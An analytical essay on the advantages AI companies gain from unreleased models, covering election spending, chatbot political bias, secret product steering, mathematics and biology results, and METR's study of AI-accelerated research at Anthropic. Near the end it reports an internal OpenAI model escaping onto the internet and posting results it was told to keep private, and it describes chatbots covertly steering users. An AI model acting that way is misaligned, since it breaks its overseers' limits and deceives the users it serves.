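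Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if its advertisements never mentioned AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that many were in safe seats. Most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED analysis cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The group and its allies had spent more than $4 million on one of the losing candidates, a Republican senator in heavily Republican South Carolina.

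Public First did better in some contested races, but only 10 of its 17 candidates won. In a New York primary in June, it spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, and he lost.

These results are weak evidence about the companies' models, although they show that close ties to AI companies do not guarantee victory. There is no public evidence that either group used an unreleased model. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future bought television advertisements, text messages and leaflets. The country also swung strongly to the Democrats, and two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Even a very good strategist might have struggled to help candidates linked to such an unpopular industry.

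Lobbying may be a better use for an exclusive model than persuading the public. A company needs to convince only a few legislators and officials, and its lobbyists can often get a meeting. The model could study each legislator's record, predict their objections and draft amendments that look harmless. Any law that passed would remain in force after the public got the same model. The danger is plausible, but no trial has compared lobbying plans from better and worse models, and trials of persuasion on members of the public are a poor substitute.

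### What a released chatbot tells its users

A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, many of whom ask about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that even if both sides in a debate can use the best models, the companies that supply them can decide which positions the models will argue for.

Chatbots from different companies already handle political questions differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six companies' systems in 7,500 conversations, using scripted users with different political identities. On abortion, OpenAI's system tended to agree with everyone, Google's refused to take a position, and Grok accommodated only conservatives, though an earlier version had accommodated liberals too. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company intended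 such a change or it was a by-product of training. In Timoneda's view, whoever controls these systems' behaviour controls a form of political speech that can change without notice and has no outside check on its content.

A shopping experiment suggests how effective deliberate steering could be. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22% of people chose one. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61% did, and fewer than a quarter of those people noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, its success rate fell to 41%, but even fewer people noticed.

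Choosing a government matters much more than choosing a book, and people may be warier about politics. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers would therefore have good reason to hide this, and it could lose influence and customers if the secret leaked.

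A company doesn't need an unreleased model for any of this. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they tested, two of which were open-weight. The company's advantage comes from users' trust and from instructions users can't see. Releasing better models sooner would not remove that advantage, and could increase it by attracting more users.

### Whether future models could be far more persuasive

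The effect could be much larger if, as Scott Alexander suggests, people are nowhere near the limit of persuasion. A future model might remember years of conversations, plan its approach over months and seem like a trusted friend. Estimates from nine-minute chats with 2025 models would then be far too low.

The trials so far show steady improvement rather than a sudden jump. The models in the 2026 trials against debaters moved people by an average of 13.9 points. A year earlier, the researchers had estimated that the best combination of existing models, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. The comparison is rough because the issues differed. The trials also ended before companies released the much stronger models of autumn 2026. There may be a psychological limit to how far anyone can be persuaded, but nobody knows where it is.

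The evidence would be stronger if a model beat expert persuaders while writing no more and no faster than they did, because its advantage would then have to come from skill. It would also be stronger if a model got people to do something costly or against their own interests, such as giving away large sums, rather than just donating part of a £1 bonus. The most useful test of the argument about power would be for outside researchers to compare a company's unreleased model with the best public one, using the same issues, instructions and kinds of people, and to contact the participants again months later.

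## Economic and scientific advantage

A company with a better model than anyone else can sell access to it or keep it for itself. A company that keeps the model can use it to trade on financial markets, invent things, or make products that compete with its customers'. Selling access brings in money straight away, but it gives customers the same capability. Paul Christiano argued that a group usually gains more by selling a technology than by hiding it. Whether that is true of AI depends largely on computing power, because a chip working on the company's own projects can't serve a customer.

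### When it pays to keep a model

Suppose a company has enough chips to produce a trillion output tokens a month with either its newest model or an older one. It could sell the new model's output for $40 per million tokens, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports as the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. The other numbers in this example are invented.

The company also has two good ideas for how it could use the new model itself. While nobody else has the model, the better idea earns $20 million using 100 billion tokens, and the other earns $6 million using another 100 billion. If the company releases the model, other people try the same ideas, and each idea earns the company half as much.

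| Choice | Own projects | Sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model and sell all the output | $0 | $40 million | $40 million |
| Release it, but use 100 billion tokens on the better idea | $10 million | $36 million | $46 million |
| Keep it for both ideas and sell the older model at $20 per million tokens | $26 million | $16 million | $42 million |
| Keep it for both ideas and sell the older model at $30 per million tokens | $26 million | $24 million | $50 million |

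Whether a company gains more by releasing a new model or keeping it for its own use depends on what customers will pay for its older model. If a rival is selling something better, the older model's price falls and the company gains more by releasing the new one. If the company is well ahead of everything else on sale, it can keep the new model and still charge a good price for the old one. Competition therefore encourages release, but a large lead over rivals removes that pressure when exclusive use is most valuable.

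One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* suggested that companies could keep making their public models better and cheaper through fine-tuning and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output). Outsiders would then never get the largest model from the newest training run, but they might not mind much. If SemiAnalysis was right about Claude 3.5 Opus, Anthropic did something like this in 2024.

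Some uses of an unreleased model depend on exclusivity more than others. A trader who spots an underpriced share makes money only until other people spot it too, so a trading model loses much of its value as soon as competitors can buy it. A patent, by contrast, still protects an invention after everyone else has the same tools. But an invention may take years to earn anything, while the company has to pay for chips every month.

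### Companies still mainly sell

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of which was an accounting charge. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter and spent about twice that, leaving an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

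Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, it would need 13 years to bring in that much. These commitments would make it hard for Anthropic to stop selling its best models, unless its own projects earned a great deal very quickly. But they will also give it an enormous number of chips, and it could later use more of them itself.

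OpenAI's releases in the second half of 2026 mostly fit this picture. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra. The company began selling the model about a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a rollout to a few organisations first and to paying customers over the following days. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the price of OpenAI's public Sol model, so the research took hardly any computing power away from customers.

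### Competing with customers

There are few documented cases of an AI company entering its customers' markets, and the clearest are in biology. Anthropic sells a research product called Claude Science to drug companies and has also started its own drug discovery programme. According to R&D World, the programme targets neglected diseases that drug companies wouldn't normally pursue, and is meant to give Anthropic experience and credibility with those customers. That makes it more of a sales tool than a rival business for now. However, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who helps lead Anthropic's life-science work, did not say what the company would do with any promising drugs it found.

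Anthropic has also used a model in this field that most of its customers couldn't access. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the company used Claude Opus 4.8 and a preview of Mythos to design small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many modern drugs do. Some of the best designs attached several times more tightly than anything previously published. Protein engineers have usually needed months for each target, so a drug company with the same model could have saved a lot of time. But two outside firms had to make and test the proteins, which takes weeks no matter what software designed them.

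These cases show that a company can use an unreleased model in a customer's field, but no AI company is publicly known to have taken over a customer's market this way.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Science is a better test of what a company can achieve with exclusive use of a model, because the results are public and others can check them. In mathematics, the company doesn't need a laboratory.

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven days later, the company announced that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. More than 10,000 copies of the model worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion output tokens,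 according to *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026).

At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, those tokens would be worth $5.2 million, five times the prize, so OpenAI evidently wasn't after the prize money. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company tried the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

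On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model, covering 372 problems. Mathematicians outside the company could not use the model then, and still could not in late November. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives no release date, though the company wrote that it was working on a responsible release.

The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The paper estimates that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing power. If the failed attempts cost the same, the whole search would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, at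 most 0.04% of OpenAI's revenue that quarter.

Many of the results were major. The model proved the unique games conjecture, which concerns the limits of finding even approximate answers to hard problems. It also proved a much stronger partial version of the Riemann hypothesis than anyone had proved before. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi quotes mathematician Alex Kontorovich saying that a human would have won a Fields Medal for it, "no questions asked".

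Another result was a theoretically faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Doubling the width and height of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the new method, compared with about 5.2 with the previous record method. Most of the world's computing power goes into matrix multiplication, so a practical improvement could save a company a lot of money, and its advantage would be greater if its rivals didn't know about the method. However, commentators quoted by thezvi had not yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice, and OpenAI published it for everyone to use.

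OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. The company also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The withdrawn and repaired manuscripts were a small fraction of the total.

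It is less clear how many of the results needed the unreleased model. One person quoted by thezvi had already solved some of the problems with public models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have been far ahead of the public in mathematics, but other companies were close behind, and it didn't stay ahead of Anthropic for long. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google had reported mathematical advances by early September, and in November an unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the full Riemann hypothesis.

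### How mathematicians responded

Some mathematicians were delighted by OpenAI's release of 700 AI-generated mathematics papers. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of "a new era", according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, found only seven of thirty manuscripts in his field relevant.

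Others objected to how OpenAI had done the work. A week earlier, AGMAI, an independent advisory group that the company had helped to set up, had published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The paper begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they do it anyway, the group wants them to publish the prompts, computing costs and number of failures, and to help pay for efforts to understand the proofs. OpenAI followed only some of this advice. It promised to fund workshops and reported how many problems it had tried, but gave the prompts for only ten results. It argued that it had to keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists.

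The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. OpenAI did not exercise power in the sense of forcing anyone to do something, but it did decide, without asking mathematicians, which of their problems to solve and when to announce the answers. Someone who had spent years on one of those problems could neither prevent this nor use the same model to compete.

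There was also a dispute over whose ideas OpenAI had used. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, Buckmaster alleged in a statement that OpenAI's effort had built on their work before it was public. OpenAI denies this. If companies did learn from their customers' unpublished work, they would have an advantage that had little to do with having a better model.

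### The CRISPR-like discovery

Anthropic faced a similar complaint in September 2026 after announcing that Claude had discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. The company had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes, which the company narrowed to the 20 most promising. One agent then noticed an unusual repeating pattern beside the gene for one of them. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, this kind of analysis might take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

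Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, responded that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared important parts with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists could not access them.

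The public evidence isn't enough to determine whether Mestre's work influenced the result. Two groups can find the same thing independently, especially if they look at similar data. Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts it used, and outsiders would need those and the training records to check the company's account.

The discovery hasn't yet given Anthropic much of an advantage, because nobody knows what the enzymes do or whether they can edit genes. But the announcement quickly pushed down shares in gene-editing companies, and anyone who knew about it in advance could have made money by betting against them. There is no suggestion that Anthropic did this, but the episode shows how a company could profit from an early result even if the science later came to nothing.

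### Why better tools don't always mean more products

A company that uses its model to compete with its customers eventually has to produce something people want. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Besides writing the code, someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

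The study covers programmers outside the AI companies, and the companies' own staff may be better at turning code into products. Still, if an exclusive model brought similar gains, three months would probably be too short for the company that owns it to overtake an established software firm. Using the model to speed up its own AI research might work better, since the company wouldn't need to find customers.

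Mathematics seems to be an exception, because OpenAI went from the start of training to hundreds of finished proofs in 39 days. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, so a company doesn't have to wait for an experiment or a buyer. But people became the bottleneck after publication. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the summaries, which filled about 40 pages, overwhelming to read.

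Most AI discoveries so far have been in fields where checking is fast, as Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges. The economist Kevin Bryan, quoted by thezvi, thinks an AI company's top priority should now be to achieve in medicine and batteries what OpenAI has achieved in mathematics. Discoveries there would be worth much more money than theorems, but progress would be slower. If each round of laboratory tests took four weeks, a company could complete only three rounds in a 90-day exclusive period. A drug would then still need years of clinical trials before the company could sell it.

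### Which gains last after release

Credit for a discovery lasts indefinitely but brings little power on its own. OpenAI was the first to publish many of its proofs, but anyone can use them for free.

The data from exclusive use may be more valuable than the credit. OpenAI has records of its model trying and failing to solve more than 3,600 problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish those problems too. The records could show where the model is weak and might help train the next one. They will become less valuable as rivals build equally good models, because those companies can then attempt the problems themselves.

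A strong market position is easier to lose than it looks. After his dispute with Anthropic, Mestre began winding down the projects he had worked on with Claude and switched to other companies' models, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. A large firm that has built its systems around one model would find it harder to switch. But customers have a good reason to try if they suspect that their supplier is competing with them, and they have another reason if it withholds its best model.

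Patents would turn a short lead into a lasting gain more reliably. They usually last 20 years and bind everyone, including people who later get an equally good model and could have made the same invention themselves. Within the exclusive period, a company would need only enough evidence to file an application, not a finished drug. With a much better model for designing proteins, it might file hundreds of applications before anyone else could start. No company is publicly known to have done this with an unreleased model, but it is the most plausible way for a few months' head start in science to affect an industry for decades.

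Capital is another lasting advantage, and AI companies have already raised a lot of it. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues in The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities* that AI companies use mathematics to attract investment. If so, an unreleased model can help raise money merely by producing impressive results. Nobody can say how much of the $81 billion came from such results, since Anthropic's sales were also growing very fast. The company can spend the money on more computing power.

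## Using unreleased models to build the next ones

Of the ways a company can use an unreleased model, AI research is the most likely to turn a short head start into a longer one. A company that uses its best model to develop a better one may already have the successor by the time the public gets the original, and it can then use the successor to develop the model after that. By contrast, a secret software flaw loses its value when someone repairs it, and a trading strategy stops making money when others copy it.

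Suppose an internal model doubles the speed of a company's research, and the company keeps the model to itself for three months. In that time the company makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in six. When it releases the model, everyone else can work faster too, but the company keeps the extra three months of progress.

The gain compounds if the next model speeds up research even more. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, says that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations in AI. A company whose AI systems were as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation could help design the next. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers suggest that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. But the process could slow down, because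 researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first and the copies would need chips for their experiments.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best evidence on whether this has begun. METR ran the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints a German translation of the summary. Anthropic showed METR its unreleased models' benchmark scores, records of how efficient its training had become, the computing power it used, its spending on AI agents and its staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

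Anthropic limited this access by turning down a few requests for data and ruling out some topics in the interviews. Two of its researchers collected much of the data and commented on the analysis, so METR depended on the company for most of its facts. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main figures. The last column of the table converts them into months of progress at the old pace.

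| Estimate | Speed-up | Progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, before adding the newest internal models | About 1.7 times | 20 months |
| Anthropic's index, with those models | 1.9 times | 23 months |
| 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 months |
| METR's overall range | 1.3 to 3 times | 16 to 36 months |

The first estimate comes from a document that Anthropic published alongside one of its small Haiku models. METR's analysis added the three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Adding them raised the estimate only slightly, but someone who could see only the public models would have missed those three models and some of the acceleration.

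METR's overall range is wider than the confidence interval because it reflects METR's judgement of all the evidence, while the interval covers only the uncertainty in the index scores. METR thinks its estimate could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

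### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Rodriguez says METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without the AI's contribution.

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from training compute growing faster. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR doubts that they could have kept it going for a year. The timing is also consistent with Claude having contributed, since growth became faster around October 2025, when Claude was becoming able to write code on its own for hours at a time. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

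The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in the faster growth of late 2025. Growth has sped up before for a different reason. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, and AI was doing far less of the research then.

The philosopher Toby Ord has another explanation for part of the increase. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, which usually brings a one-off improvement. Allowing for this, Ord estimates a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that the index scores were just the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic had allowed it to publish, not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

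That reply is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say how much they depended on the removed material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

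Still, METR's staff did not expect a large acceleration, so they were probably not looking for reasons to report one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong.

### The August risk report

METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated this acceleration. METR had also read a private version of the report and other internal data, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

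This mattered because Anthropic had promised to have much stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time it reached a threshold of two years' progress in one. The public report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, so the public statement was true, but readers couldn't tell how close the company was to its threshold. Anthropic later wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold.

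### Why staff say twelve times

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

These figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls. Enthusiastic users may be more likely to answer a poll, and it is hard to estimate how long a year's work would have taken without a tool you use every day. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff are, but the experiment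 shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps.

People may also overestimate the gain by counting work they would never have done by hand. If Claude builds a polished chart in ten minutes that would have taken a researcher two hours, the gain is much smaller than twelvefold when the researcher would normally have made do with a rough sketch.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold productivity gain, taken literally, would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, even in meetings and when thinking. The post considered that very unlikely for Mythos Preview.

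### A bottleneck example

Even an accurate report of someone's own productivity would overstate the effect on the whole company. Suppose a researcher spends 40 days of a 100-day project writing code, 20 planning and interpreting experiments, and 40 waiting for the experiments to run. A new model makes the coding ten times as fast and the planning and interpretation twice as fast.

| Situation | Coding | Planning | Waiting | Total | Speed-up |
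|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 days | 20 days | 40 days | 100 days | – |
| AI helps with coding and planning | 4 days | 10 days | 40 days | 54 days | 1.9 times |
| AI does both instantly | 0 days | 0 days | 40 days | 40 days | 2.5 times |
| AI helps as in the second row and also chooses better experiments | 4 days | 10 days | 20 days | 34 days | 2.9 times |

In the second row, the researcher does 60 days' work in 14 and could truthfully report being more than four times as productive. The project finishes only 1.9 times as fast, because the experiments take as long to run as before. Even perfect programming and planning could not raise the speed-up above 2.5 if the project still needed the same experiments. In the last row, the model also chooses experiments so well that they need only half as much computing time, and the speed-up rises to 2.9.

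Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's research as a whole sped up nearly as much.

### Estimating the gain from code

Another way to estimate the productivity gain is to start by counting output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain.

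Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, worked out what eight times the code might mean for research. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output is the square root of code multiplied by other work:

uplift = √(8 × 1) ≈ 2.8

The answer depends little on how well coding and other work substitute for each other. If they are poor substitutes, researchers soon have all the code they can use and move their time to other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so part of the extra code comes from the extra hours spent on it.

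The quality of the code matters more. AI tends to write longer programs than people. In METR's experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for similar tasks. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the increase in code at Anthropic from 8 times to 4.4 times, and the uplift to about 2.1. Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush suspects that much of the remaining code has little value, and that the real increase may be closer to 2.5 times. That would make the uplift about 1.6.

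Kwa then uses a formula from Greenblatt to convert a researcher's uplift into a speed-up for the whole company:

company speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, Kwa's figure of 2.8 gives a speed-up of about 1.8 times, close to METR's estimate. The self-reported twelvefold uplift would give 3.9 times, well above the top of METR's range. The exponents are only a guess, but the comparison suggests that an uplift of two or three times fits the index better than one of twelve.

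### What the models do in the research

METR heard that AI mostly speeds up Anthropic's work by assisting people, though it saw signs that models working alone would soon contribute more. Anthropic rates each part of its AI research from level 0, where AI plays no role, to level 5, where AI works fully on its own. By August 2026, Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. At level 4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. It had not reached level 5 in any area. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

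OpenAI has published less about how much AI speeds up its research. In mid-2026 it disclosed that the share of its computing power used for writing internal code had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, so some of the growth reflects that small base. The figure also measures only how much computing power OpenAI put into the work, not how much faster its research became.

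Other data from OpenAI and Google suggest slower progress in real work than in benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at the length of tasks that models complete for the companies' own staff. At OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic. METR's study is about well-specified tasks, so these data don't contradict it, but they are a reason to doubt that messier research has sped up as much.

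### Whether the leader pulls away from rivals

A company can speed up without increasing its lead. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. His check supports the claim that Anthropic got faster, but doesn't show that it pulled away from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

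Rivals probably get similar help from their own internal models. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos Preview announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If two companies speed up equally, the leader's advantage in time does not grow, which Kokotajlo compares to two cars on a slip road.

The reply is that the front-runner has the better assistant. Greenblatt thought that the gains were largest at Anthropic, followed by OpenAI and then Google DeepMind, because of differences between their best internal models. Anthropic's polls give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that its newest model really makes staff twice as productive as Mythos 5 does, and that a rival has only the equivalent of Mythos 5. With equal computing power, Greenblatt's formula gives:

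2^0.55 ≈ 1.46

Anthropic's research would go almost one and a half times as fast as the rival's. After three months, it would have gained about six weeks of progress, measured at the rival's pace. If the rival then built an equally good model, Anthropic would keep that gain but stop adding to it. To keep adding to it, Anthropic would need to have the better assistant generation after generation.

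By the same formula, the rival could make up for its worse assistant if it had about 2.3 times as much computing power. Hoarding models is therefore costly for the leader, because sales pay for chips. Todd estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. If that difference had lasted, Anthropic could have had both the better assistant and more money for computing power, but only if it kept selling models that its rivals could also use.

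METR found no sign that a shortage of chips, data or ideas would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more detailed data. Better judgement about experiments would make chips less of a constraint.

Ideas also spread between companies. Meta has reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to attract researchers from its rivals, and those who move take what they know with them. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping others go faster. This suggests that some of Anthropic's speed-up comes from methods others could copy, and that its lead depends partly on keeping those methods secret.

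A company can also lose the use of its own assistant for a while. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew an internal model after the model found a way onto the internet and posted benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. One employee described the withdrawal as a good sign for safety that came "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI later improved the safeguards and let staff use the model again.

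General release should end most of this advantage, provided rivals can use the public version for their own research. Anthropic's abandoned policy of secretly giving worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems would have preserved part of the advantage. So would safeguards that block work on pretraining, as one researcher said Claude Fable 5's did. In those cases, rivals could buy the model but couldn't use it for the work that matters most to their own next model.

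## What lengthens and shortens the delay before release

A company that speeds up its research with an unreleased model loses most of that advantage once rivals can buy the model. That gives it a reason to wait, but companies have usually released their best models, or equally good ones, within months. Competition and the need for money speed up release, while safety work, scarce chips and fear of copying delay it. Governments can also overrule a company's decision, as the US government did in June 2026.

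### What AI researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully help to build the next generation. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

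The table gives the most common reasons and the number of interviews in which each came up.

| Reason | Likely effect | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model would help competitors | Keep it internal | 12 |
| Chips that serve customers can't do research | Keep it internal | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | Keep it internal | 6 |
| The company needs revenue and investment | Release it | 10 |
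| Governments would intervene | Release it | 7 |
| The company's business or culture favours openness | Release it | 6 |
| Customers can find uses that the company would miss | Release it | 4 |
| Secrets leak anyway | Release it | 3 |

One interviewee thought $100,000 of computing power might produce AI research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If so, customers would have to pay ten times what the computing power costs before selling became the better choice for the company. This holds only while the company has enough good research to use it on.

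Copying is a worry because rivals can train their own models on the output of another company's models. Another interviewee expected companies to hold back their largest models partly for this reason, and to sell cheaper models distilled from them.

A startup founder thought researchers overestimated the chance that AI companies would keep their models secret. The founder said these companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors that revenue is growing. A researcher at an AI company added that these companies know very little about most fields besides AI, so they have more to gain by selling to people who know those fields.

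Competition encourages a company to release a model mainly when its rivals have equally good ones. If the company is well ahead, releasing its model would give rivals a better tool for their own research.

Most interviewees who expected governments to intervene thought officials would stop companies from keeping such models to themselves. One imagined the FBI raiding the company. In June 2026, the US government instead made a company withdraw a model that the public was already using.

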